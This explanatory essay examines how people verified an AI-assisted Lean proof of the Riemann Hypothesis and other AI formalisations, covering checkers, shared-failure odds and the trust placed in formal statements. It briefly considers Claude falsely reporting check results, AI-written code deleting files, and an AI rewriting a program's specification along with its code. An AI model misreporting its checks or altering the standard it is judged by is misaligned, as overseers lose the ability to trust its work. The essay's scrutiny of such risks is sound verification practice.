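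The definition also depends on `riemannZeta`, which takes much more work to define. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how its authors developed the theory of this function and its relatives in Mathlib. They used it to prove a known theorem of Dirichlet about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and a wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. Their article appeared 16 months before Alpöge's release, so they didn't write the statement to suit his proof. According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested whether the proof leads to other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. One well-known equivalent limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a certain estimate, and doesn't mention the zeta function. Deriving a statement like that would be good evidence that Mathlib defines the function correctly.

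Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of people repeated the compilation and got the same 61.6-gigabyte exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that by 22 November a rebuild on a machine with no network connection had reproduced it byte for byte. A build can succeed without the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists checking that the build includes that file.

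To check that the code proves the right statement, members of the community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar mode in con-leche confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one in the challenge. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered their definitions. The exported challenge has 51,692 declarations (definitions and theorems), compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. People therefore have to vouch for at most 3.5% of the declarations, almost all of them from a library that experts had already reviewed.

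### The checkers' verdicts

The axiom audit listed only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the compiler trick Trail of Bits used in its fake proof of Fermat's theorem. That trick still worked in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used.

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, on every compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
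| con-leche (newest version), on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on every compiled module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second run | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | – |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running on 20 November | – |

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor can run alongside others. Multiplying the number of threads by the running time gives at most about 37 hours of processor time for nanoda and three and a half hours for con-leche.

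The five modules that lean4lean first failed to accept contain long calculations, and the checker reached its default step limit before finishing them. It had not found an error, and all five passed after Sutherland raised the limit. The older con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses a "reflexive" type, which they don't support. Values of such a type can contain functions that return values of the same type.

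The communities also list con-ron among the checkers that accepted the proof. Sutherland's log from the evening before includes only the older con-ron, so presumably somebody ran a newer version in between. The communities list Lean's official kernel as having checked the exported proof, but ENTER.CO reports that two such runs by Sutherland were still in progress on 22 November. Somebody else's run may have finished first. The conflict is minor, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

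### Why ten checkers may be no better than two

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. How likely that is depends on whether the bugs have a common cause.

Suppose a proof is invalid, and each of two checkers has a 1% chance of accepting it. If they fail independently, the chance that both accept it is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If they contain the same mistake and fail only because of it, the chance remains 1%, and eight more checkers with that mistake would not lower it. In the table, each checker's failure rate stays at 1%, while the share of that rate that comes from a common cause varies.

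| Chance of a shared failure | Two checkers both accept | Five checkers all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

If two checkers have even a 0.1% chance of failing for a shared reason, the risk of missing an error is about ten times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding three more checkers that share the same weakness barely reduces that risk, so the best checker to add is one that would fail for different reasons.

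The chance that an accepted proof is invalid also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are invalid. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 claimed solutions to a famous problem are invalid, and each checker accepts every valid proof and 1% of invalid ones. If two checkers failed independently, they would both accept about 0.1 invalid proofs for each valid one, so about 9% of the accepted proofs would be invalid. If both checkers always failed on the same proofs, they would accept about ten invalid proofs for each valid one, and about 91% would be invalid. Real kernels fail on far fewer than 1% of ordinary proofs, but a shared bug still matters most when people or AI systems submit many invalid proofs.

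Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, because programmers have written the versions in different languages. Using different languages helps with coding mistakes but not with mistakes in a shared design, such as the Collatz bug that lean4lean inherited from the official kernel. In the Riemann case, nanoda and con-leche also read the same exported file, so a fault in the export program could have affected both. Lean4lean and Lean's own kernel read the compiled modules instead, which makes an export fault an unlikely explanation. All the checkers would also accept a proof of a theorem that was stated incorrectly, even if none of them had a bug.

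Claude is another possible shared cause. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, and Claude also wrote con-leche and its correctness proof. The same company's AI therefore helped to produce the proof, one of the checkers and the log of the results. Sutherland published the files, their hashes and the commands, so anyone with Lean 4.36.0, about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did so and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Since many people have compiled the code and Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, a false report by Claude is very unlikely to explain the result.

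### Correct but not understood

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, speaking while the checks were still going on, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. He added that one has to make sure a Lean proof proves the intended statement. A day later, with most of the results in, Faisal's (2026) *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* quoted Sutherland as putting the chance of anything "fishy" at "approximately zero". Sutherland's confidence seems justified, since the statement is standard and several different checkers agreed.

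Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto also considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands it yet. Mathematicians had wanted a solution largely for the understanding they hoped it would bring. Terence Tao said in March, eight months before the release, that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's code may well contain such ideas, but other mathematicians can't use them until somebody extracts them. Alpöge hopes to explain the argument himself, and the communities that certified it say they look forward to explanations of its new ideas.

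People can come to understand an AI proof fairly quickly. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on a proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had already worked out how that argument goes.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad was the thesis adviser of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own incomplete proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad considers Masullo's proof credible and free of major gaps, but Masullo says it is in no state to submit, and mathematicians are still working through its 900 pages. They can therefore be confident in Alpöge's proof, which nobody understands, sooner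 than in Masullo's, which its author understands. If Masullo's proof is correct, it will confirm the theorem by a completely different route, but it won't show whether Alpöge's steps are valid.

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics also protested, questioning whether such work counts as an advance for the discipline. Other researchers dismissed this as an attempt to protect the profession. Both the group's objection and Conrad's are about what a mathematician owes to readers, not about an error in the proof, so a checker can't settle them.

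The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the release, and even with immediate publication it could not have awarded the prize before late 2028.

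For some purposes, a proof only needs to be correct. Many papers prove results by assuming the hypothesis or a more general version of it. If the formal theorem covers the version a paper assumes, the paper's results no longer depend on that assumption, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's "generalised" hypothesis covers one family of relatives of the zeta function, the Dirichlet L-functions, so results that assume more remain conditional. The papers' own arguments may also contain mistakes, because most are informal.

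### OpenAI's manuscripts

The papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 had much weaker support. Only about 45% of the 722 came with any Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over the sign error had none. Those three are the only known failures among the roughly 400 papers without code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the informal write-ups impenetrable, so the count is probably low mainly because few people have read them.

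Lean code doesn't show that the other papers are correct either. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, with no restrictions. Buzzard points out that the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. He calls this result impressive, but the full conjecture still rests on the informal proof. The same is true of the other papers whose code leaves out the main theorem. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the formal and informal versions differ in subtle or significant ways. When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had systematically checked the whole collection against his four questions. He had no reason to think that the code would fail any of these checks, but readers couldn't yet assume that it would pass.

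A later release shows how a valid proof can accompany a misleading claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced results in particle physics, including what it called part of the solution to another Clay problem, on Yang–Mills theory. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University website, argued that the code proves less than OpenAI had announced. The proof shows that certain approximations have a limit, but it doesn't establish enough of the limit's properties. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes existence proofs of this kind unless their authors establish such properties by other means. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can compare the theorem with the official description. If the criticism is right, a proof checker couldn't have found the problem, because the discrepancy is between the theorem and the press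 release.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

AI systems have also formalised mathematics that people had already proved. In September 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof in 11 days. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it works, but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had not seriously doubted the theorem, and people could easily check its statement, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

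AI-written code may be reliable without being worth reusing. In Anthropic's announcement, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that jlebar (2026) started, Buzzard said that such AI-written formalisations were now robust enough for others to build on. A month later he and his co-authors wrote that this one probably had little lasting value. In an earlier case described by Avigad and colleagues, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The mathematicians already working on that formalisation found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up the AI's code.

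Theorems with complicated statements are harder to trust. On 27 October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, including most of the 26 "sporadic" groups that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved. But a proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. A definition that included every simple group would make the theorem true and easy to prove, but worthless.

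The table compares how much unreviewed material people would have to read before they could trust each statement.

| Formalisation | Unreviewed definitions behind the statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | None, since the statement is in Mathlib |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Practically none |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only, as proposed for a public collection) | Part of more than 10,000 lines |
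| Stacks Project | Most of the library's own definitions |

The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes through equations. Hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to it since 2005. In November 2026 Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole work. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes how AI agents turned 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. The agents worked in parallel and found many of their tasks themselves.

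Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as a library whose definitions people and AI agents can import into new proofs, which makes mistakes in definitions more serious than in the Fermat code. A proof about a badly defined object would pass every checker, and so would all later work based on it. A wrong definition would often make some known theorem in the library unprovable, so it is reassuring that thousands of theorems were proved, though not for definitions that few theorems use.

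Axiom Math's *Stacks Project in Lean* divides its library into two parts. StacksCore contains code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards. StacksFrontier contains AI-written code that nobody has reviewed in this way, although Lean has checked its proofs. Every result carries its four-character tag from the original, so a reviewer can find the matching passage quickly. Contributors must get a maintainer to approve the exact Lean statement of a new formalisation before they start on the proof. This is sensible, because it saves human attention for the statements. But a mathematician who imports a definition from StacksFrontier still has to review it or accept the risk.

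### What the same standard would demand of software

The four questions apply to AI-written programs too, but they are harder to answer:

1. **Does the specification match what people need?** Someone other than the program's author should write or approve it, as with the challenge file for the Riemann Hypothesis. It should cover speed, memory and bad input as well as correct results.
2. **Does the program build from the published source?** Several people should compile it separately and get identical files.
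3. **Do the proofs cover the program that users run?** This includes the parts that read files or talk to other programs, and any translation between the verified version and the compiled one.
4. **Are the proofs valid?** The developers should run every proof, use more than one checker where possible, and list everything they assume about the compiler and the hardware.

The specification is usually the hardest part. Mathematicians have agreed for generations on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, and its formal version is only a few lines long. Hardly any program has a specification that short and widely agreed on. De Moura presented the Lean version of zlib as proved correct, but it has no theorems about its archive reader, and one of the two faults Claude found was there.

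A program is also more dangerous to use than a proof. Buzzard opened the Fermat code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Readers can check an exported proof without running the author's code, but a program must run to be useful, often with access to private files or a network. Even a program with excellent proofs should therefore have only the permissions it needs.

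Programs also keep changing, so each new release needs new answers to all four questions, whereas a theorem needs checking only once. Computers can repeat most of the work, and size may not be an obstacle, since most of the checks on the Riemann proof's 17 million lines finished within a day. But people have to reread the specification whenever it changes, and an AI system that can rewrite a program overnight can rewrite its specification just as quickly. People can keep the rereading manageable by settling the specification first and letting the AI change only the code and the proofs.

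When developers can't write a full specification, they can still prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes outside its own folder or never sends a password over the network. A person can read such a statement in a minute. The proof protects users from that harm even if nobody has read the code, but it doesn't show that the program does what it is supposed to do.
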